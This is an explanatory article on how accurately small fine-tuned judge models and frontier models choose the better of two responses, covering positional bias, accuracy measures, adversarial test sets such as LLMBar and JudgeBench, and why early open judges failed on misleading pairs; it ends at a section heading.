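# Small fine-tuned judge models and frontier models as judges: the accuracy gap on adversarial response pairs

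## What is a judge model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A judge model is a language model that evaluates the responses of other language models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to choose the best of several candidate answers, and to supply a training signal for improving a model's answers. The practice spread in 2023, when researchers began using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for grading that paid human raters would otherwise have done. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's choices with people's on open-ended chat questions. The two agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

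Agreement on ordinary chat answers is a fairly easy standard to meet, because the better answer usually looks better too. Judging is harder when the worse answer is more polished, or when two solutions look alike and only one is correct. Much of the research since 2023 has been about how well judges handle such pairs, and whether a small model trained for judging can match a frontier model (one of the strongest general models available at the time).

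### Pairwise comparison

A judge can give a single response a mark, or check it against a model answer. The most common task, though, is pairwise comparison: choosing the better of two responses to the same question. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write it as a mapping:

$$(Q, R_1, R_2) \longrightarrow (C, V)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the responses, $V$ is the verdict and $C$ is an optional written explanation that comes before the verdict. Omitting the explanation saves time and compute, because the judge outputs little more than a letter, but including it lets the judge work through the problem before deciding. The input also includes instructions on what counts as better. Singh and colleagues, for instance, tell the judge to put correctness first and ignore style, length and formatting. Some prompts allow a tie as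 a third verdict.

In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, and ten responses already make 45 pairs. Scoring each response separately avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that separate scores can miss small differences between two answers.

### Prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and reward models

A prompted judge consists of a general model, not trained for judging, and the instructions it follows. Changing the instructions can change its accuracy. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with two different prompts on 350 response pairs, each containing one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when asked only for a preference and 56.6% when the prompt made it write its own answer first.

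A fine-tuned judge is a general model, called its base model, that has been trained further on examples of evaluation. Most are small, with up to about 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and most have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

A reward model, by contrast, scores one response at a time, so comparing two responses means comparing their scores. Developers built reward models mainly to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, but the models can also serve as judges.

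Cost was an early reason to use a small judge instead of a frontier model. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) put the price of using GPT-4 to grade four model variants, at four sizes each, on 1,000 items at over $2,000. Judging is now much cheaper. In *Our Own Jev* (2026), an account of one organisation's in-house judge, a large prompted judge that reasoned in prose cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions and took 1.77 seconds per session. The two prices are only loosely comparable because the tasks differ, but cost now matters mostly to people who judge in bulk.

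The other reasons for avoiding hosted judges have held up better. Text sent to a hosted model leaves the organisation, including any sensitive parts that a filter misses. Companies also update and withdraw hosted models, so a score measured today may be impossible to reproduce later. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for image captions, gives this as its most important reason for leaving out proprietary judges. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, lists cost, privacy, unannounced version changes and delay, nearly the same reasons that Kim and colleagues gave three years earlier.

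Privacy and reproducibility are arguments for open weights, not for small size. An organisation could download a very large open model, freeze it and run it in-house, but it would need more expensive hardware than a small model requires.

### How developers train a judge

Training usually starts from comparisons whose right verdict is already known. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model complete evaluations, each with an explanation and a verdict, and train it to reproduce them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two evaluations of the same comparison, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, and makes the first more probable relative to the second. In reinforcement learning (RL), the judge generates its own evaluations during training, and the training algorithm rewards those that end in the right verdict.

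Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. For example, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 100,000 responses with written feedback and scores, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to produce the same kind of feedback. Distillation works with both SFT and DPO, and Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher for both. But SFT does not require a teacher. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their judges on the judges' own evaluations, keeping only those with the right verdict.

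### Positional bias

A judge's verdict often depends on which of the two responses comes first in the prompt, a tendency called positional bias. Zheng and colleagues measured it by generating two similar answers to each question and showing them to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer 75% of the time. The test was harsh, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

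Newer models still have this problem. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot responses that contain advertising, eight prompted judges changed their verdict when the responses were swapped in 31.4% of cases on average, and the most consistent judge did so in 24.4%. These judges could call a tie, so some of the changes were between a win and a tie rather than full reversals. Small models can be far worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a rate of 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared with 25.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since a newer Qwen model half the size of the Llama model had a rate of 44.4%.

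Not all judges favor the same position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did not consistently choose the same response in 908 comparisons. In 794 of them it chose whichever response came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either position.

A larger test set does not remove position bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points for the response shown first, and 25 points for the worst-affected system. Running every pair in both orders corrects for this. The experiments in *J4R* (2025) found that judges become less consistent as the task gets harder, so running both orders matters most on hard pairs.

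### Average accuracy and consistent accuracy

Running both orders gives two verdicts per pair, which researchers combine in different ways. Average accuracy is the share of correct verdicts over both orders. Consistent accuracy is stricter and counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right when both orders are considered together, so contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

Suppose a judge works through 100 pairs, which makes 200 verdicts. On 60 pairs it picks the better response both times. On 16 it picks the worse response both times. On the remaining 24 its verdict changes with the order, so it is right once and wrong once. Its average accuracy is (120 + 24) / 200, or 72%. Its consistent accuracy is 60%. In general, if a percentage $a$ of pairs are right in both orders and $b$ depend on the order, then

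$$\text{average} = a + \tfrac{b}{2}, \qquad \text{consistent} = a$$

and the gap between the two measures is always half the share of order-dependent pairs.

The measures differ most for judges that only guess. The table gives the expected results on 100 pairs for three ways of guessing, alongside the worked example.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Depends on order | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
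|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 | 24 | 16 | 72% | 60% |
| Flips a coin for every verdict | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first response | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses once per pair and sticks to it | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50% |

The chance level for average accuracy is 50%, however the judge guesses. For consistent accuracy, it depends on how the judge guesses, and papers use different figures. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues put it at 50%, while Xu and colleagues put it at 25%. Singh and colleagues tested open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters before any judge training and found consistent accuracies between about 26% and 41%, which are below chance by the 50% figure but above it by the 25% figure.

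Neither line is right for every judge. When a judge that cannot tell good responses from bad picks the same one in both orders, it is right half the time, so its expected consistent accuracy is half the share of pairs on which its two verdicts agree. Suppose two judges both have a consistent accuracy of 35%. The first is wrong in both orders on 10% of pairs and contradicts itself on 55%. Its average accuracy is 62.5%, so it can tell good from bad to some extent, but positional bias hides much of that ability. The second is wrong in both orders on 35% of pairs and contradicts itself on 30%, so its average accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. A consistent accuracy above 50% beats every kind of guessing, but below that a reader also needs the average accuracy or the rate of agreement between orders to tell such judges apart. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*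 (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the LLMBar test set, reported both average accuracy and agreement rate.

Consistent accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat ties the same way. Tan and colleagues also count a pair as correct if the judge is right in one order and calls a tie in the other. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would score 33%, compared with 11% if both verdicts had to be right. *PandaLM* (2023), which introduced an early fine-tuned judge, instead turns contradictory verdicts into ties.

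Some papers show the judge each pair in only one order. If that order is random, the result is a noisier estimate of average accuracy, but if it is fixed, the result can be meaningless. In an early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much a judge's verdicts depend on its prompt, the correct response always came first, and most judges got a perfect score that reflected only that order.

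Response order doesn't affect a reward model's verdict, because the model scores each response separately. Barring equal scores, its average and consistent accuracy are therefore the same, and random scoring would give 50% on both. This gives a reward model an advantage over a pairwise judge on consistent accuracy, even if it is no better at evaluating the responses.

Judges that score responses separately can produce ties when the scale is coarse. In *J1* (2025), the version that did this tied on as few as 9% of pairs, while the best pairwise version was inconsistent on up to 20%. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's five-point scores conflicted with its own pairwise verdicts in 23.3% of cases. The pairwise verdicts were also sometimes circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

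### Sampling error

Test sets of difficult pairs tend to be small, since someone has to construct and check each pair. A different draw of equally good pairs would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula for the size of this error, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of pairs:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs and 7.4 points on the 46 pairs that Zeng and colleagues wrote by hand for LLMBar. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on those 46 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy of about 36% to 64%. For average accuracy, the formula can overstate the standard error because a pair can score a half, but running 350 pairs in both orders does not generally amount to 700 independent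 questions.

Measured accuracy is also noisy because many judges give different verdicts when run again on the same pair. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise due to which questions happened to be in the test. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the first kind but not the second.

When two judges have taken the same test, comparing their verdicts on each response pair uses information that their total scores leave out. The difference between their scores depends only on the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. Comparing the judges on those pairs removes the luck they share, such as an unusually easy set of questions. In Wang's example, where two models score near 50% on a test of 164 questions, a comparison of totals alone requires a gap of 11 points for statistical significance. Comparing the models question by question lowers that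 to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench with one prompt and 56.6% with another, or 178 and 198 correct pairs out of 350. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 5.7-point difference is not significant, since it would have to be about 7.4 points. But if the prompts differed in correctness on only 60 pairs, with the better prompt right on 40 and the other on 20, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1.4 to 10 points, and the improvement would be significant. If they differed on 150 pairs, split 85 to 65, it would not be. Both cases produce the same total scores, which is why Miller asks for technical reports to include the paired differences and their standard errors.

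## How are response pairs built to mislead a judge?

Researchers make hard pairs in two main ways. For an adversarial pair, they write or select a worse response that looks better than it is. For a correctness pair, they use two responses that look alike, only one of which reaches the right answer. The best-known adversarial pairs are in LLMBar, and the best-known correctness pairs are in JudgeBench.

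A judge that relies only on how responses look will get most adversarial pairs wrong, so its average accuracy can fall far below 50%. Its accuracy on correctness pairs is near 50%, because appearance doesn't indicate which response is correct. The two kinds of pair also require different abilities. Reading the question carefully is usually enough to judge an adversarial pair, but the judge often has to solve the problem itself to judge a correctness pair.

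### LLMBar

Zeng and colleagues wanted pairs in which one response is objectively better. Labels in earlier collections often reflected taste. In AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences, annotators agreed with each other only 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. One AlpacaFarm prompt asked for any yes-or-no question. The responses were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the first was labeled as better.

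LLMBar contains 419 pairs. The 100 natural ones come from AlpacaFarm and another existing collection, but the researchers checked them by hand, discarding pairs like the lunch question and editing others. For instance, one prompt was to invert the sentence "The trees were covered with snow", which could mean several things. The researchers changed it to ask for a syntactic inversion and replaced one of the answers with "Covered with snow were the trees".

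The other 319 pairs are adversarial. Zeng and colleagues first produced candidate pairs in which the worse response was likely to look good, then kept the ones that fooled ChatGPT. They produced candidates in four ways, one for each of LLMBar's adversarial subsets.

| Subset | Pairs | Where the worse response comes from | Example of a worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | An existing answer to a similar question in the same dataset | Asked for the surface area of a cube with side 4, it explains the general formula |
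| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT, answering a similar question that GPT-4 wrote | Asked what "smaller fish to fry" means, it explains "bigger fish to fry" |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, with instructions to seem right without helping | Asked to make up a nickname, it offers "Nickname" |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves | Asked what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017, it describes the region at length and leaves out the referendum |

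For Neighbor, the similar question has to be close to the original but not so close that one answer would do for both. Given an instruction $I$ from a dataset $D$, the retrieval rule is:

$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents the meaning of a text. The threshold $\epsilon$ excludes near-paraphrases, and $I'$ is the most similar instruction that remains. The better response answers the original instruction $I$ and usually comes from a fairly weak model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama. The worse response is the dataset's own answer to $I'$, which comes from a stronger writer (ChatGPT, an older OpenAI model or a person, depending on the dataset). The judge must therefore choose between a plain answer to the question and a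 better-written answer to a different one.

GPTInst works the same way, except that GPT-4 writes the second question. ChatGPT almost always failed at this. GPT-4 succeeded but kept swapping a phrase for a related one, so these pairs are less varied than Neighbor's. In GPTOut, there is no second question, and GPT-4 is asked to write a convincing bad answer directly. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad, which helps explain why the subset is so small. Zeng and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage when judging bad answers it wrote.

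Four ChatGPT judges, each with a different prompt, then compare the two responses in each candidate pair in both orders, which gives eight verdicts per pair. The researchers drop the pair if most verdicts favour the response that is supposed to be better. They check the remaining pairs by hand and correct or discard the faulty ones.

The cube pair shows why the manual check is necessary. The original instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with side length 4, and its neighbour is about how to calculate the surface area of any cube. Llama answered the original with 144. The dataset's answer to the neighbour was a short explanation ending in the formula $6s^2$. The pair passed the filter before a researcher noticed that 144 was wrong and changed it to 96. In the final pair, "96" is the better response because the explanation never gives the number the user asked for.

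When the ChatGPT judges saw that pair, the response that was supposed to be better gave a wrong number, so it was reasonable to prefer the other response's correct formula. A filter that keeps pairs where ChatGPT disagrees with the label will collect bad labels along with hard pairs, so the quality of LLMBar depends on people having caught the bad labels. A few labels are still debatable. In the nickname pair, for example, the preferred response asks the user for an interesting fact about themselves and offers no nickname.

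To test the labels, Zeng and colleagues drew 80 pairs at random and gave each to two team members who had not helped build the set. The two agreed on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial pairs. Careful readers therefore seem to find the adversarial pairs no harder than the natural ones. The samples are small (the 95% intervals run from about 70% to 97% for natural pairs and 86% to 98% for adversarial pairs), but agreement is high enough to leave little doubt that a good judge could score far above chance.

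The filter also changes what a low score means. A candidate survives only if at most four of the eight verdicts are right, so the four ChatGPT judges cannot have averaged more than 50% on the surviving pairs before the hand edits. When asked only for a preference, ChatGPT scored 32% on the adversarial pairs and 79% on the natural ones. The filter lowers other judges' scores to the extent that they share ChatGPT's mistakes, and a small model trained on ChatGPT's verdicts might share many of them. It would not lower the score of a judge whose mistakes were unrelated to ChatGPT's, although the polished wrong answers could still mislead that judge. A score below 50% on LLMBar is therefore evidence of a particular weakness and doesn't imply that the judge would do worse than chance on everyday pairs.

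### JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues started from the idea that if a model gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, it will probably have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This lets them turn any set of hard questions with checkable answers into pairs of one right and one wrong response, without anyone having to write a deceptive one.

JudgeBench draws on college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning and maths problems from LiveBench, and contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers checked every answer against the known solution. They dropped questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for the rest. Of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, only 347 produced both kinds of answer, and the researchers kept 154 of those,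 11 from each of 14 subjects. With 98 reasoning pairs, 56 in maths and 42 in coding, the total comes to 350.

Automatic checking can reject correct answers. The MMLU-Pro prompt told GPT-4o to write the letter of its chosen option five times in a row. In one case it chose the correct option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", and the checking program marked the answer wrong. In a pair built from that response, both answers would be right, and a judge could match the label only by spotting the typo. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers as well, and discarded every response on which the two checks disagreed.

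Using one model to write both responses removes several shortcuts for the judge. Two different models would differ in style, and the weaker one's errors might be easy to spot. A judge might also favour its own answers. In JudgeBench, the correct responses average 562 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the incorrect ones 561. Individual pairs can still differ in length, but always choosing the longer response shouldn't help a judge much.

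One of the MMLU-Pro pairs is about a noisy communication channel. The question sets the noise power at 1, limits the power of the channel's output to 2, and asks for the capacity in bits. Both responses start from the standard formula, in which $P$ is the power of the signal and $N$ that of the noise:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

The wrong response sets $P = 2$ and gets 0.7925 bits. The right one applies the limit to the output, which is signal plus noise, so the signal power is 1 and the capacity is 0.5 bits. Both responses state a formula, substitute numbers and report a result. The writing doesn't reveal the error, so a judge has to notice what the limit of 2 refers to.

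The label depends only on the final answer. The MMLU-Pro prompt tells the model to guess if it can't work out the answer, so some responses labeled correct may be lucky guesses with bad reasoning. A judge that rejects one of these for its reasoning is marked wrong.

The larger bias is against the model that wrote the responses, because the method keeps only the questions that model answers inconsistently. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested five judges on both sets.

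| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% | −19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% | −7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% | −4.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% | −0.9 |

All five judges did worse on Claude's pairs, so some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop must come from those pairs being harder in general. But the three judges that wrote neither set lost only 1 to 7 points. Claude's set also has a larger share of MMLU-Pro questions, but reweighting Claude's category scores on GPT-4o's pairs to match that mix only lowers its total from 64.3% to 63.8%. Most of the drop seems to come from Claude judging its own answers. The effect is large enough to reverse the ranking, with Claude 8 points ahead of GPT-4o on GPT-4o's pairs and 9 points behind on Claude's pairs.

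(These figures are consistent accuracies and LLMBar's are average accuracies, so Claude's 44.8% is not comparable with a score below 50% on LLMBar.)

For a long time, GPT-4o was the frontier model that developers of small judges tried to beat, and JudgeBench tests it on pairs selected because it was uncertain about the answer. A small judge that beats GPT-4o by a few points on JudgeBench, as the one in *J4R* does, might not beat it on pairs written by another model.

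To see whether 350 pairs were enough, Tan and colleagues expanded the MMLU-Pro portion from 154 pairs to 770. Six models kept the same ranking, but some scores moved by about 4 points.

### Later and broader test sets

*RewardBench* (2024), a test for reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety, uses both kinds of pair. Its adversarial pairs come from LLMBar, so good scores on both benchmarks are not independent evidence. Its correctness pairs match a sound maths solution with a faulty one, or working code with buggy code. Tan and colleagues report that the best reward models had reached 97% on the maths and code, probably because the models had trained on some of the same data. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the top reward models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the chatbots trained with them.

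*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the recycled prompts with new ones written by people. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, though some of that drop may come from the change in format. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the set as 1,865 cases in six subsets: factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties subset, each case has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% rather than the 50% it would score on pairs. A model that prefers the good response to any single bad one 90% of the time would prefer it to all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. The maths and precise instruction cases, which a program can check, are the closest to correctness pairs.

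*RM-Bench* (2024) combines the two designs. It tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences in content and whether style makes it miss them. Of nearly 40 reward models tested, even the best did little or no better than chance when style was misleading.

PPE Correctness, half of the test collection introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, consists entirely of correctness pairs. *S2J* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, MATH, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA and the short programming tasks of MBPP Plus among its sources. PPE differs from JudgeBench mainly in which models wrote the responses. According to *J4R*, PPE's responses come from weaker models such as Llama 3 8B, whose errors may be easier to find. PPE also shows each pair in only one order. The *J4R* experiments used both orders and measured consistent accuracy, so their PPE scores can't be compared with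 the original ones.

*J4R* also introduced ReasoningJudgeBench, which applies the JudgeBench method to new sources and again uses GPT-4o to write the responses. Its 1,483 correctness pairs cover maths, multi-step questions, specialist knowledge, and everyday reasoning about causes and common sense. It is four times the size of JudgeBench but puts GPT-4o at the same disadvantage. It may also slightly favour the *J4R* judges, which were trained on questions from one of its sources, a set of logical reading problems called ReClor.

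Programming suits this method because running the code settles which answer is right. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 response pairs built from contest problems. In 2,103 of them the judge compares two solutions, and in 2,409 it compares two repairs of a faulty program. In both cases, the better program passes every test and the worse one fails at least one. In the remaining 840, the judge sees two test cases, each an input with a predicted output, and only one prediction is right. Models newer than GPT-4o, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the responses, and their errors are often subtle.

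Jiang and colleagues also label pairs as easy, medium or hard according to how many of the strongest judges got them right. This is a milder version of LLMBar's filter. As with LLMBar, low scores on the hard pairs are partly a result of the selection, at least for the judges used in the sorting and similar ones. The later conference version, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests how judges react to renamed variables and misleading comments. Such changes can make an incorrect program adversarial as well, for example when a comment describes it as correct.

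*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests instruction following, as LLMBar does, but with almost the opposite selection rule. Each of its 842 instructions is broken into a checklist of about five requirements. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses, and people, or a script where one existed, checked each response against the list. A response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. This gives 9,145 comparisons, and a judge ranks about seven responses per instruction instead of choosing between two.

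Annotators then reviewed the comparisons, and Wen and colleagues kept the 71.2% that two reviewers accepted. The guidelines required reviewers to remove any comparison in which the worse response had better style or writing, whereas LLMBar's method is designed to find those cases. The *IF-RewardBench* comparisons are therefore closer to correctness pairs, and a judge that favors polished writing could do reasonably well on them and still fail on LLMBar.

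## Why did judges that matched GPT-4 on their own tests fail on adversarial pairs?

In 2023, several research groups fine-tuned small open models as judges and reported accuracy close to GPT-4's. Huang, Qu and colleagues tested four of these judges on LLMBar in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024; Findings of ACL 2025). On the adversarial pairs, the four judges scored between 25% and 31%, while GPT-4 scored 73%.

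One proposed explanation, that fine-tuning turned the judges into narrow classifiers, is probably only part of the answer. A Llama 2 chat model without judge training, the kind of model two of the judges started from, did almost as badly on the same pairs. Most of the weakness seems to have existed before the judge training, which did not remove it.

### Four early judges

PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus all started from Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, or from Vicuna, a version of Llama tuned for chat.

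| Judge | Base model | Training data | Source of labels | What the judge outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | LLaMA | 300,000 response pairs | GPT-3.5 | A verdict, a short reason and its own reference answer |
| JudgeLM-7B | Vicuna | 100,000 response pairs | GPT-4 | A score for each response, then reasons |
| Auto-J-13B | Llama 2 Chat | Pairs from human preference collections | People or GPT-4 (accounts differ) | A verdict on a pair, or a critique and score for one response |
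| Prometheus-13B | Llama 2 Chat | 100,000 responses written by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Feedback and a score from 1 to 5 for one response |

The PandaLM researchers wanted a cheap way to compare models trained with different settings. They took instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000, and collected answers from five models of about 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-3.5 to compare the answers and discarded any comparison whose result changed with the order of the answers.

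Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, spent about $4,000 on GPT-4's evaluations. To reduce positional bias, they trained the judge on copies of the pairs with the two responses swapped. JudgeLM gives its scores before its reasons, so a user can stop it before it writes the reasons. The 7-billion-parameter version, stopped at that point, judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight GPUs.

Huang and colleagues list Auto-J's labels as human, but *Self-Judge* (2024) describes Auto-J as distilled from GPT-4. Both could be right if GPT-4 wrote the evaluations for pairs that people had already labeled.

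Unlike the other three judges, Prometheus was not trained to compare responses. It scores one response at a time, using a rubric that describes what each score means. To use it on a pair, a researcher compares the two scores, as with a reward model.

### Close to GPT-4 on their own tests

These judges only roughly matched GPT-4, even on their own tests. *PandaLM* reports 59.3% accuracy for its 7-billion-parameter judge and 66.5% for GPT-4 on 999 human-labeled pairs. Huang and colleagues reran the judges on one another's tests and found the following results on each judge's own test.

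| Home test | Fine-tuned judge | GPT-4 | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's | 82.4 | 84.2 | Accuracy (%) |
| PandaLM's | 69.0 | 75.8 | Accuracy (%) |
| Auto-J's | 53.6 | 56.9 | Agreement (%) |
| Prometheus's | 0.86 | 0.74 | Correlation with the labeled scores |

Only Prometheus beat GPT-4, and GPT-4 had written the labels on Prometheus's test. GPT-4 also produced the labels Huang and colleagues used for JudgeLM's test. A later version of GPT-4 agreed with those labels 84.2% of the time, and JudgeLM agreed 82.4% of the time. JudgeLM's result is a real achievement for a model with 7 billion parameters, but both figures measure agreement with GPT-4 and don't show how often the verdicts were correct.

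The pairwise judges generalized to each other's tests. JudgeLM scored 68.2% on PandaLM's test, less than a point below PandaLM, and Auto-J scored 72.2%, three points above PandaLM. But all these tests consist of ordinary chat answers. JudgeLM's pairs, for example, are random draws from the answers of 11 models and a reference answer, so in many pairs one answer is probably much better than the other.

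### The scores on LLMBar

Huang and colleagues found these accuracies (in per cent) on LLMBar's natural pairs and its four adversarial subsets. The last column is the unweighted mean of the four adversarial accuracies.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 42.6 | 26.1 | 26.7 |
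| Auto-J-13B | 70.0 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 46.8 | 23.9 | 28.3 |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |

JudgeLM was about 2 points behind GPT-4 on its own test. It was 31.5 points behind on LLMBar's natural pairs and 42 points behind on the adversarial pairs, so three quarters of the adversarial gap appears on pairs that nobody designed to be misleading. With only 100 natural pairs, the 31.5 points could easily be 10 points too high or too low, but even a 20-point gap would be far from parity. A preference for polished writing can't be the whole explanation, since the worse responses in the natural pairs aren't systematically more polished.

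The GPT-4 row needs a correction. Huang and colleagues label the model GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023, but all five numbers are identical to those Zeng and colleagues had published for the June 2023 version with a prompt that asks only for a preference. Huang and colleagues seem to have copied the row, so it shows an older GPT-4 with the weakest prompt that Zeng and colleagues tried.

The rows may also use different measures. GPT-4's scores are average accuracies and include half pairs (75.0% of 46 pairs is 34.5), while the fine-tuned judges' scores all correspond to whole numbers of pairs, to within a tenth of a point. Either the fine-tuned judges saw each pair in only one order, or their scores are consistent accuracies. If they are consistent accuracies, GPT-4's comparable score would be 67.6%, because its verdicts agreed between orders on 89.0% of the adversarial pairs. JudgeLM's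 gap would be about 37 points instead of 42.

Ties are a bigger problem, at least for Prometheus. Every LLMBar pair has a better response, but Prometheus often gives both responses the same score. Zeng and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version and got 47.7% accuracy on the adversarial pairs, apparently counting each tie as half right. Prometheus gave the two responses different scores on only 53.0% of pairs. Ties on the other 47.0% contributed 23.5 points to its accuracy, so it chose the better response on 24.2% of pairs and the worse one on 28.8%.

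That 24.2% is close to the 25.0% that Huang and colleagues report for the smaller Prometheus, which suggests that they counted ties as wrong. If so, Prometheus was roughly guessing on adversarial pairs, and their statement that it did worse than random is misleading.

The other judges can call ties too, and Huang and colleagues don't give tie rates in their table. But if JudgeLM were guessing whenever it picked a winner, it would have to call more than half of the Neighbor pairs ties to score 23.1%. It seems more likely that the polished response did mislead JudgeLM, though perhaps less often than the table implies.

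In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues had reported a milder version of the same weakness: JudgeLM-7B scored 92.2% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs but 56.1% on its hard chat pairs, which include LLMBar's adversarial ones. The hard set also has some easier pairs, but they don't seem enough to explain the gap between 56.1% and the 31.1% on LLMBar. A different treatment of ties might explain it.

### Unfamiliar formats, longer conversations and single aspects

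The judges also did badly when the task changed but the responses weren't designed to mislead them. JudgeLM and PandaLM had been trained to compare pairs of responses. When Huang and colleagues had them score single responses on Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with the labels at about 0.4, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus and 0.74 for GPT-4. Auto-J, which had been trained on both formats, reached 0.61.

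Prometheus, by contrast, scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test when asked to choose between two responses in a single prompt. Rating the responses separately raised that to 54.2%, still 28 points below JudgeLM.

All four judges had trained on single exchanges. On MT-Bench's multi-turn conversations, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, and GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on single aspects of quality. For factuality they used HaluEval, where the judge has to say which answers, summaries and dialogues contain made-up facts. Guessing would score about 50% if half of them did. Auto-J scored 58.3% on question answering and 63.1% on dialogues, Prometheus 47.9% and 51.0%, and GPT-4 72.5% and 84.5%. The gap was smaller on SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two responses. Auto-J scored 86.9% there, JudgeLM 82.5% and GPT-4 98.8%, but PandaLM scored only 57.0%.

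For these tests, Huang and colleagues rewrote the judges' prompts to name the aspect being judged. They then ran Auto-J and Prometheus with the original, general prompts and found little difference. Auto-J's accuracy on HaluEval's questions, for example, was 59.6% with the general prompt. They concluded that the two judges no longer understood instructions. But on SALAD-Bench, the safety prompt raised Auto-J's score from 71.8% to 86.9%, which contradicts their conclusion because Auto-J was clearly using at least some of the prompt's instructions.

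### Did fine-tuning turn the judges into classifiers?

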